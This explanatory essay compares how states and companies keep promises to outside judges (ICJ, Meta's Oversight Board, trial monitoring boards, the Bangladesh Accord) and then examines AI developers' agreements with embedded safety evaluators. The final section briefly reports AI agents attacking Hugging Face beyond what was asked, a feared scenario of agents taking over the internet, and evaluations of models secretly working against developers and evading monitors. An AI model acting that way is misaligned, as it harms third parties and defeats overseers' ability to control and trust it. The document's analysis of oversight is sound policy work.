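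Llamzon objects to the one-year rule in general, since handing over territory where people live can take longer even if everyone means well. He also complains that these statistics come without accounts of what happened after each judgment. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) lists every such dispute that states had taken to the ICJ or its predecessor, so readers can at least check the cases behind an analysis.

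States' compliance record looks better under a less strict definition. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance with final judgments of the International Court of Justice since 1987*, asked whether the parties had accepted the judgment as final and made a reasonable, good-faith effort to carry it out. He found that states had fully complied with most judgments and that none had been directly defiant, though compliance with five judgments had been worse than with the rest. Constanze Schulte, whose book covers 1946 to 2003, also judged the record generally satisfactory. She listed six cases of open refusal, all before 1987, some of which ended in compliance. Albania, for example, settled with Britain over damage to two warships in the Corfu Channel, but carried out the settlement 47 years after the judgment.

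Llamzon distinguishes defiance, in which a state rejects a judgment as invalid, from slow or partial compliance. El Salvador and Honduras complied slowly with a judgment on their border. They had fought a war in 1969, and took the dispute to the Court by special agreement in 1986. In 1992 the Court gave Honduras about 300 of the 440 disputed square kilometres. Both governments accepted the judgment at once, but some 15,000 people lived in the disputed areas, and ten years later surveyors had marked only 120 of the border's 233 miles. Honduras complained to the Security Council in 2002. The Council did nothing, but Llamzon credits the complaint with making El Salvador more conciliatory. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, also lists international pressure among the influences on compliance.

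Shigeru Oda, a judge of the Court for 27 years, thought states would comply only if both really wanted a settlement, so suing an unwilling state was close to useless. Llamzon replies that three of Paulson's five troublesome judgments came from special agreements. This shows that a special agreement does not guarantee compliance, but to show that compliance is equally good in other cases, he would need to compare the proportion of troublesome cases in each group.

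Llamzon also found no open defiance of a final judgment since 1986, but one dispute Llamzon was hopeful about later ended in noncompliance. In 2004 the Court told the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not informed of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to obey, but also withdrew from the agreement that had let Mexico sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that he could not give such an instruction, and Texas executed one of the 51, José Medellín, that August. The federal government never denied that the judgment was binding, but under American law it could not make Texas comply.

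Colombia came closer to defiance. In 2012 the Court awarded Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia had treated as its own. Colombia then withdrew from the Pact of Bogotá, the treaty by which many Latin American states accept the Court's jurisdiction, and its president declared that the judgment could not apply without a new treaty. The withdrawal took a year to take effect, and Nicaragua filed another case the day before it did. In 2022 the Court found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights in those waters. As with the United States in 1984, the notice period kept Colombia under the Court's jurisdiction but did not make it comply with the judgment.

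States comply with interim orders less often than with final judgments. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and a Kremlin spokesman rejected the order the next day. Under a rule in force since February 2026, the Court may require states to report by a set date on what they have done to carry out interim orders, according to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog. A state told to report can still refuse to comply with the order, but it will have to say so in writing or miss the deadline.

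The optional clause is better evidence than special agreements of how far to trust a deference pledge, because a state can decline to make a special agreement about any dispute it could not bear to lose. Ginsburg and McAdams found that the best predictor of compliance was whether the losing state had contested the Court's jurisdiction at the start. States complied most often when they had not contested it, that is, when they still wanted a ruling after learning what the dispute was.

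The 40% figure may overstate how well general promises hold, because it covers only states that had made a declaration, had not excluded the subject and had not withdrawn in time. But these were disputes that one side had refused to settle or submit voluntarily, so some of the defendants would probably have conceded nothing without a judgment.

### How a ruling can settle a dispute without force

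Many states obeyed rulings that nobody could enforce, and Ginsburg and McAdams offer an explanation that does not depend on conscience or on the value of future dealings. They observe that two states may want the same territory but both want to avoid fighting over it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an island is worth 4 to each of two states. If both insist on having it, they fight and each loses 3. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets the island. If both hold back, they share it.

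| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each state wants to insist if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will insist. If nothing settles which state should yield, each insists 40% of the time in the game's symmetric solution. They then fight in 16% of such disputes, and each receives an average payoff of 1.2.

Suppose an arbitrator awards the island to A, and both states hear the ruling. B expects A to insist, so B does better to yield and get 0 than to fight and lose 3. A expects B to yield, so A insists. Neither gains by departing from the ruling, even if they will never deal with each other again. The ruling is what game theorists call a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to act on. Before the ruling, each state has an even chance of winning 4, worth 2 on average, which is better than the 1.2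 it can expect without an arbitrator, so both have reason to accept one.

The parties can also learn from a ruling. States often follow conventions, such as leaving territory to whoever possessed it first, but they may disagree about the facts or about what counts as possession. In 1931 Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland, which Denmark also claimed. Both countries had accepted the optional clause, and in 1933 the League's court ruled for Denmark. Norway revoked its claim two days later. Because the court had studied the evidence, Norway could learn something from the ruling about the strength of its own case and about how firmly Denmark would hold out.

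The theory fails when the loser would rather fight than yield. If B is so strong that it would gain 1 from a fight instead of losing 3, it will insist whatever the arbitrator decides, and A, which still loses 3 from a fight, will give way. This is roughly what happened between Nicaragua and the United States, which had no reason to fear a Nicaraguan attack. Ginsburg and McAdams themselves treat the use of force as the limit of what the Court can do. Argentina's generals may have made the same calculation about Chile in 1978, with less justification.

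A ruling must also be clear enough for both sides to read it the same way. Hungary and Slovakia brought a dispute about dams on the Danube to the Court by special agreement, and in 1997 the Court told them to negotiate a solution under their existing treaty. Each could still claim that the judgment supported its position. Llamzon considers this the one wholly problematic case among the five he examined, and suspects that the Court gave the two states too little guidance.

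Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. If states obey only when it suits them, we would also expect them to comply over small border disputes and refuse over wars. Llamzon adds that a government may want to give up territory but be unable to risk angering its voters, and that a foreign court gives it someone to blame. This excuse works better when another state brought the case without the government's consent, because the government never chose to put the land at risk. Nigeria's leaders, for example, could tell the public that they had opposed the case over Bakassi and lost.

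A company that has promised to obey an evaluator has no rival claimant ready to fight if it disobeys, so the ruling does not settle a dispute between equals. The ruling may still work as a focal point for the people around the company. Customers, insurers and engineers who would hesitate to leave on their own may leave if each knows that the others have seen the same order to stop. The evaluator has to publish the order in clear terms for this to work.

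## What companies did after accepting outside reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to obey an outside board's decisions about which posts to remove or restore. Drug companies let independent committees monitor the results of their clinical trials and advise them when to stop. In 2013, after a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh, clothing brands agreed to independent safety inspections and to arbitration that courts could enforce. Obeying could cost some of these companies much more than others.

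### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Oversight Board in 2018. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company called the board's decisions on content binding and promised to carry them out promptly. Under the board's 2023 charter, users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a post, and the board chooses which requests to take. It judges whether Meta's decision was consistent with Meta's policies and values. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on the post unless doing so could break the law, but if the board also recommends a change of policy, Meta only has to consider it and respond publicly, now within 60 days.

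Meta funds the board through a trust and appoints the trustees. It cannot take back money it has already committed, and the trustees cannot remove a board member over a content decision. Nobody can amend the charter without the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board.

In December 2025 the Oversight Board wrote in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that Meta had kept its promise to honour rulings on posts. Meta claims in *oversight board facts* that it has implemented every one. Both have an interest in saying so, but the rulings are public, and a user who won an appeal but didn't get the post back would probably complain.

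These rulings cover very few posts. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Thirty-one of them were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta has reversed itself after learning that the board was looking at the post. Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in one quarter. A rate just under that would mean more than 100 million mistakes in three months. Meta has to apply a ruling to identical posts in a similar context only where it finds this feasible.

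Policy recommendations reach much further. By August 2025 the board had sorted Meta's responses to them as follows.

| The board's assessment | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta published proof of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Meta published proof of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta said it had done the work or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
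| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The board could confirm that Meta had at least partly adopted about a third of its recommendations. Four months later, the board wrote that Meta had "implemented" 75% of them, but the similar figure of 74% in the annual report included work in progress and unproven claims. In March 2026, Meta gave a figure of 80%, which included recommendations whose feasibility it had only promised to explore.

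Meta also decides for itself when it has carried out a recommendation. After it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track what spread on social media, the Oversight Board asked it to give former CrowdTangle users access to the replacement within three weeks of their applications. The board would consider the recommendation carried out once Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75% had received access on time. In the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta refused to share such a list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete.

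Still, some of the changes were substantial. Meta began labelling AI-generated images and videos on the board's advice. It also relaxed a rule that had led it to remove many harmless posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". The board's own analysts later found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5%.

#### The suspension of Donald Trump

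Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and soon asked the Oversight Board whether the decision was right. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty. It accused the company of avoiding its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the board, and gave it six months to choose a proportionate response. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years from the original date. It let Trump back in early 2023.

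Facebook complied with the Oversight Board's decision, but the board had left the hardest question, how long to keep Trump off the platform, largely to Facebook, as long as the company could justify the penalty under clear rules.

The company also controlled much of the evidence. The board had asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. A whistleblower later revealed details of cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra reviews before Facebook removed their posts. In October 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about the system in the Trump case.

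#### Why Meta obeys on posts and not always on policy

In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta loses almost nothing by removing one video, so its gain from a breach in the repeated-game condition is close to zero. It will obey even if it cares only slightly about the board's goodwill. Suspending a country's leader, by contrast, could have led his government to block Facebook there. Policy changes can also require new software and retrained reviewers, or lead people to post less, and these burdens continue after the case that prompted the change is over.

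In January 2025 Meta made much larger changes of its own, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and lifting several restrictions, including one on calling gay people mentally ill, as described in The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the old approach had produced too much censorship. Many observers thought he wanted to please the incoming Trump administration. In April the board objected in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published no information about any earlier review of their effects on human rights. It made 17 recommendations in response.

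Meta had not broken any promise to its Oversight Board, because the charter lets the board apply Meta's policies but lets Meta write them. A company that accepts rulings under its own rules can avoid rulings it dislikes by changing the rules. The board may also be asking less of Meta, since Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the board has become more permissive about harmful speech.

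Meta was still obeying individual rulings in 2026. That September, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have taken down a fake video of a Scottish politician talking about refugees, and Meta agreed to remove it, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). The board also called Meta's rules on AI fakes fundamentally inadequate, and Meta had 60 days to respond to its proposed changes.

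Meta also funds the board, so it can let the board close without breaking its promise to obey the board's rulings, though it cannot take money back to punish a particular ruling. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that Meta had cut the board's funding and might stop paying after 2028.

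### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

A drug company should not watch the results of its own trial as they come in. If its staff knew that patients on the new drug were doing better, they might treat or assess later patients differently. But someone has to notice if the drug is killing patients. Many sponsors, the companies or agencies responsible for trials, therefore have the results watched by a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who do not otherwise work on the trial.

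The sponsor of a clinical trial usually appoints and pays the members of the board that monitors it. The board sees how patients on each treatment are doing, while the sponsor normally sees only figures for all patients combined. After each review, the board recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. Under 2006 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the sponsor decides whether to follow that recommendation.

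A drug company promises less in writing than Meta does, but it would face much greater risks if it ignored the board's recommendation to stop a trial for safety. The FDA can halt the trial, the ethics committees that approved it can withdraw their approval, and doctors can refuse to enrol patients. The company also needs the FDA's permission to sell the drug, and the agency can ask for the board's minutes before deciding.

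#### Rules for stopping and unexpected harms

Sponsors and statisticians write some stopping rules before a trial begins. If a drug has no effect and a board tests the accumulating results five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at the early reviews. Under a common method named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, a board making five reviews would stop at the first only if chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in 100,000 trials. By the fifth review, the threshold for that probability rises to about 4%.

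These rules work less well for harms that nobody expected. In the late 1980s, a large American trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would save the lives of heart attack survivors. The researchers originally planned to test only for a benefit. In April 1989 the monitoring board found that 56 of 730 patients taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. It recommended stopping both drugs, and the sponsor, a US government health institute, did so.

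Following a board's advice can cost a company a great deal. By late 2006 Pfizer had spent about $800 million developing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug. In a trial of some 15,000 patients, the monitoring board found 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer abandoned the drug the same day, 2 December, and the company's market value fell by about $21 billion when the stock market reopened. This is only weak evidence of deference, because once Pfizer knew about the deaths, it had little hope of selling the drug and would probably have stopped even if it had promised nothing.

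#### How often sponsors follow the advice

No reliable figure exists for how often sponsors follow their monitoring boards' advice. The US government's trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, shows whether a trial has a board but not what the board recommended. Sponsors seem to rarely refuse advice to stop a trial for safety reasons. An overall compliance rate would be hard to interpret because most reviews end with a recommendation to continue, which doesn't require the sponsor to change anything.

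The best-documented departures from these promises concern the information companies release. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board had seen newer data that put the figure between 69% and 74%. It told the company and the government institute helping to run the trial that AstraZeneca had chosen outdated and potentially misleading results. The institute made the complaint public within a day of the announcement, and two days later AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76%.

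Orexigen, a small American drug company, broke the rule that early trial results stay secret. In March 2015 it published early results suggesting its weight-loss drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by 41%. Later results from the same trial did not support this. The disclosure compromised the trial, which ended that May, and Orexigen still had to give the FDA a study of the drug's effects on the heart.

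### The Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M, Primark and Adidas, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*.

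The brands agreed that an independent chief inspector would have their suppliers' factories examined and the findings published. They promised to make suppliers finish the repairs he required by fixed deadlines, and to negotiate prices that let the suppliers afford the work. They would stop buying from any supplier that refused to make the repairs. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives heard complaints first, and either side could then go to arbitration. Courts in a losing brand's home country could enforce the award.

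The brands had promised in advance to accept the inspectors' judgement, without knowing which factories would fail or how much the repairs would cost, and the unions could enforce that promise. Engineers found more than 100,000 hazards at about 1,600 factories. By the spring of 2018, near the end of the original five-year agreement, factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards found at their first inspections, and the Accord had barred around a hundred suppliers for failing to cooperate. But most factories had missed deadlines, and only a small minority had completed every repair.

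#### The two arbitrations

In 2016 the unions began arbitrations against two brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) does not name them. The unions claimed that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or ensured that the suppliers could pay for them. The brands objected that the joint committee had never decided the complaints, but the arbitrators agreed to hear both cases.

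Both brands settled before any ruling on the claims, the first in December 2017 and the second a month later. IndustriALL reported that the second brand promised $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 for a union fund. That was only about $13,000 per factory for repairs. The brands had met all the terms of the settlements by July 2018, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

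The arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and Landmark Arbitration Rulings*. Customers could not tell which brands to avoid, so the brands' reputations probably suffered little. The prospect of an enforceable award seems to have pushed them to pay.

Using that right was expensive, however, and the unions relied on free representation from Covington & Burling, a large American law firm. Two arbitrations among some 200 companies may mean that most companies kept their promises, or that the unions could not afford to bring more cases.

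#### What enforceability added

Several large North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, refused to join the Accord, partly because they feared being sued. In July 2013 they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results and stopped buying from suppliers that did not make repairs. But no union had signed its agreement, and no union could take a member to arbitration for failing to support repairs.

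| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Factories | About 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Repairs reported complete | About 85%, spring 2018 | 93%, end of 2018 |
| Suppliers cut off | Around 100 | Around 180 |
| Could unions demand arbitration? | Yes | No |

The Alliance's figures look at least as good as the Accord's, but they are weak evidence that enforceability added little. Many factories supplied members of both groups, so the Alliance could report repairs that the Accord had helped to bring about. Cutting off the worst factories also raises the average for the rest. In 2016 four labour organisations used the Accord's inspection records to check 175 factories covered by both groups. They found that 62% still lacked proper fire exits, although the Alliance had described many of the factories as on track. All four had signed the Accord as witnesses,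 so they were not neutral, but anyone could check the published records.

The Bangladeshi government ran a separate inspection programme for factories that supplied neither group, and by 2018 these had completed well under half of their repairs. Some were smaller and poorer than the factories supplying the Accord or the Alliance, which accounts for part of the difference. But the Accord and Alliance factories also had a much stronger reason to make repairs, because their foreign buyers were threatening to leave. Both groups used this threat, and it probably explains most of what they achieved.

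Enforceability probably mattered more for the brands' own conduct. Threatening a supplier did a brand little harm, but helping to pay for repairs reduced its profits, and the public could not easily see whether it was helping. An Accord brand that paid too little might face arbitration, but workers' representatives could not bring such a claim against an Alliance member. The $2 million settlement is the clearest evidence of a difference, though it covers only one brand. Binding arbitration evidently did not deter most Accord brands, since many signed successor agreements in 2018 and 2021 that kept it.

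### Comparing the promises

| | Scope | Cost of obeying | Who can see a breach | Who can compel the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, individual posts | Posts the board selects, judged under Meta's rules | Usually tiny | The user and the public | Nobody has done so |
| Meta, policy | Any content policy, but Meta promises only an answer | Sometimes large | The public, in part | Nobody, unless a law separately requires the change |
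| Trial monitoring boards | One trial, including unexpected harms | Sometimes an entire product | The board, and the regulator if it learns of the advice | Drug regulators and ethics committees |
| Bangladesh Accord | Fire and building safety at suppliers' factories | Moderate for most brands | Unions and inspectors, but often not customers | Arbitrators and courts |

No company in these arrangements obeyed a ruling that required a major sacrifice, that it believed was wrong, and that nobody could have forced it to accept. Meta's compliance with rulings on posts comes closest to deference without enforcement, but Meta gave up little by complying. Pfizer gave up a valuable product, but the deaths gave it good reason to agree with the board.

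The companies also seem to have considered the consequences before they promised anything. Meta accepted binding rulings on single posts but kept control of its policies, and Walmart avoided the Accord's arbitration clause. A high rate of compliance among companies that sign may therefore partly reflect which promises they were willing to make. The brands that joined the Accord are the best counterexample, because they accepted open-ended repair costs and the risk of arbitration over them. However, they joined within weeks of a disaster that had killed more than 1,100 people, when refusing would have harmed them unusually badly.

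## What AI developers have promised their outside evaluators

AI developers, like the clothing brands in Bangladesh, made their promises soon after an accident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before developers first promised to admit embedded evaluators. None of the reported terms obliges a developer to stop training or hold back a model when an evaluator tells it to. The strongest terms give an evaluator roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff and let it publish conclusions that the company cannot block.

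### The promises of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. As a first step, he wanted every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

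Amodei writes in the essay that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Evaluators would have a veto if a company could not proceed without this confirmation. But the tasks he gives them do not include deciding whether a company may proceed, and he presents their work mainly as a way to verify other commitments. An evaluator in this role can establish that a company has exceeded a limit on its pace set by somebody else.

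Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September cites similar statements posted by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI, as quoted by ITPro, says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The Accord contains no clear instructions on how to carry out these assessments, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. A company could therefore meet its obligations under the Accord while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access, so it matters whether OpenAI is trying to fulfil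 the Accord or Altman's promise.

### The argument over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators independence before agreeing with them on what it meant. Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

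Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Its normal practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

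РБК-Україна reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside researchers' report and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions were unchanged.

The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch embedded evaluators, and stopping evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Employees may be less candid if a colleague is watching. If the second restriction applied to whole organisations, it could leave an evaluator with a single client and therefore little to gain from a reputation for honesty.

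### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. This could matter more than formal interviews, because staff may mention problems that METR did not know to ask about.

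METR is free to publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can announce that a model is too dangerous to release, but Anthropic has not promised to withhold the model in that case.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is on the lowest of the three tiers. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic has reason to be cautious with an evaluator it does not know well, but SecureBio may feel that a harsh review would hurt its chances of moving to a higher tier.

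METR is more independent because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations. It still depends on developers for access. They also supply it with tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of AI models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

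### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's 5 November report came from a separate project that began before Anthropic promised to embed evaluators. From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If it is, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than anyone has prepared for.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the evidence Anthropic provided. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

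METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

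In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's higher output does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also found no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

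The full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing evidence was commercially sensitive and that helping other developers go faster would increase the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the arguments.

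The agreement Anthropic announced in October gives it a narrower right to redact. If METR's first report as an embedded evaluator is missing just as much evidence, the narrower wording will have made little difference.

METR also criticised Anthropic's disclosures. After comparing public and private versions of the August risk report with other internal data, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. METR published this two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In May, METR (2026) had also found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose problems included a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. These criticisms are good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic in public, but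 not that Anthropic will change a decision in response.

The November report also bears on the if-then commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond to dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' findings with the policy. Her personal view was that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. If Anthropic had promised to let METR decide whether the threshold had been crossed, METR would have had to give a formal answer, and Anthropic would have had to act on it.

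### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that the team will test, all of them about models secretly working against their developers:

1. OpenAI's training did not encourage this behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
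3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's team can see relevant code, data and training records, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training, but only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI selects which employees the team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must send any follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI.

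Apollo may not publish information based on what an employee said in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, but Apollo can find no record of this. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report that refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but cannot publish the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also makes it hard to report undocumented problems, which an evaluator may only be able to learn about from staff.

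OpenAI promised not to withhold or redact information just because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will find this promise hard to check, because a damaging document may also contain trade secrets and OpenAI decides which reason to give. Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to an assessment of the monitors. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that an outside team should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar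 questions. OpenAI has promised considerably less access than that, offering samples of saved models, training records and monitoring records.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a more ambiguous role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Refusing such an offer would show some independence, but helping a developer improve its models is different from judging whether they are safe.

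Transluce will come closest to the release decision. According to Infobae, it will assess whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for the public. It might find, for example, that managers had released a model despite a failed test. But Transluce has agreed only to study these decisions, which OpenAI will continue to make.

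Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's vow, but he welcomes them because OpenAI made them voluntarily and he considers the evaluators credible. He also finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the White House Accord. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. On the reported terms, the criticism that the agreements fall short of the vow is fair, because an ordinary OpenAI researcher can presumably question a colleague without waiting for the company to select one. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

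### Comparing the terms with published standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories set five minimum conditions, under which companies should choose independent evaluators, use several with different expertise, let them be open about their methods and findings, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies could still redact reports, but only for a limited time and to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI meets the condition on using several evaluators more clearly than the one on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to the standard on both access and publication.

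The research organisation GovAI also published recommendations in September. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists seven questions that any such arrangement has to settle. The table applies them to the two agreements with the most detailed published terms.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models working against their developers |
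| Information gathering | Similar systems to Anthropic's risk teams, and open conversation with staff | Agreed models and data, and staff selected by OpenAI |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Timing | During training as well as afterwards, under Amodei's pledge | Covers training, testing and internal use |
| Terms of engagement | Anthropic has no veto over findings | OpenAI may withhold information on stated grounds |
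| Disclosure | METR publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions | Apollo publishes two reports, but OpenAI may redact supporting evidence |
| Escalation | No reported duty to act on a finding | No reported duty to act on a finding |

When an evaluator finds something serious, an escalation arrangement might let it alert the board, require managers to answer within a week, or suspend a training run until they do. GovAI recommends clear escalation mechanisms, continuous assessment, and detailed reports at least every three months. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with a company's board. At Anthropic, this would let METR reach the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust without going through management.

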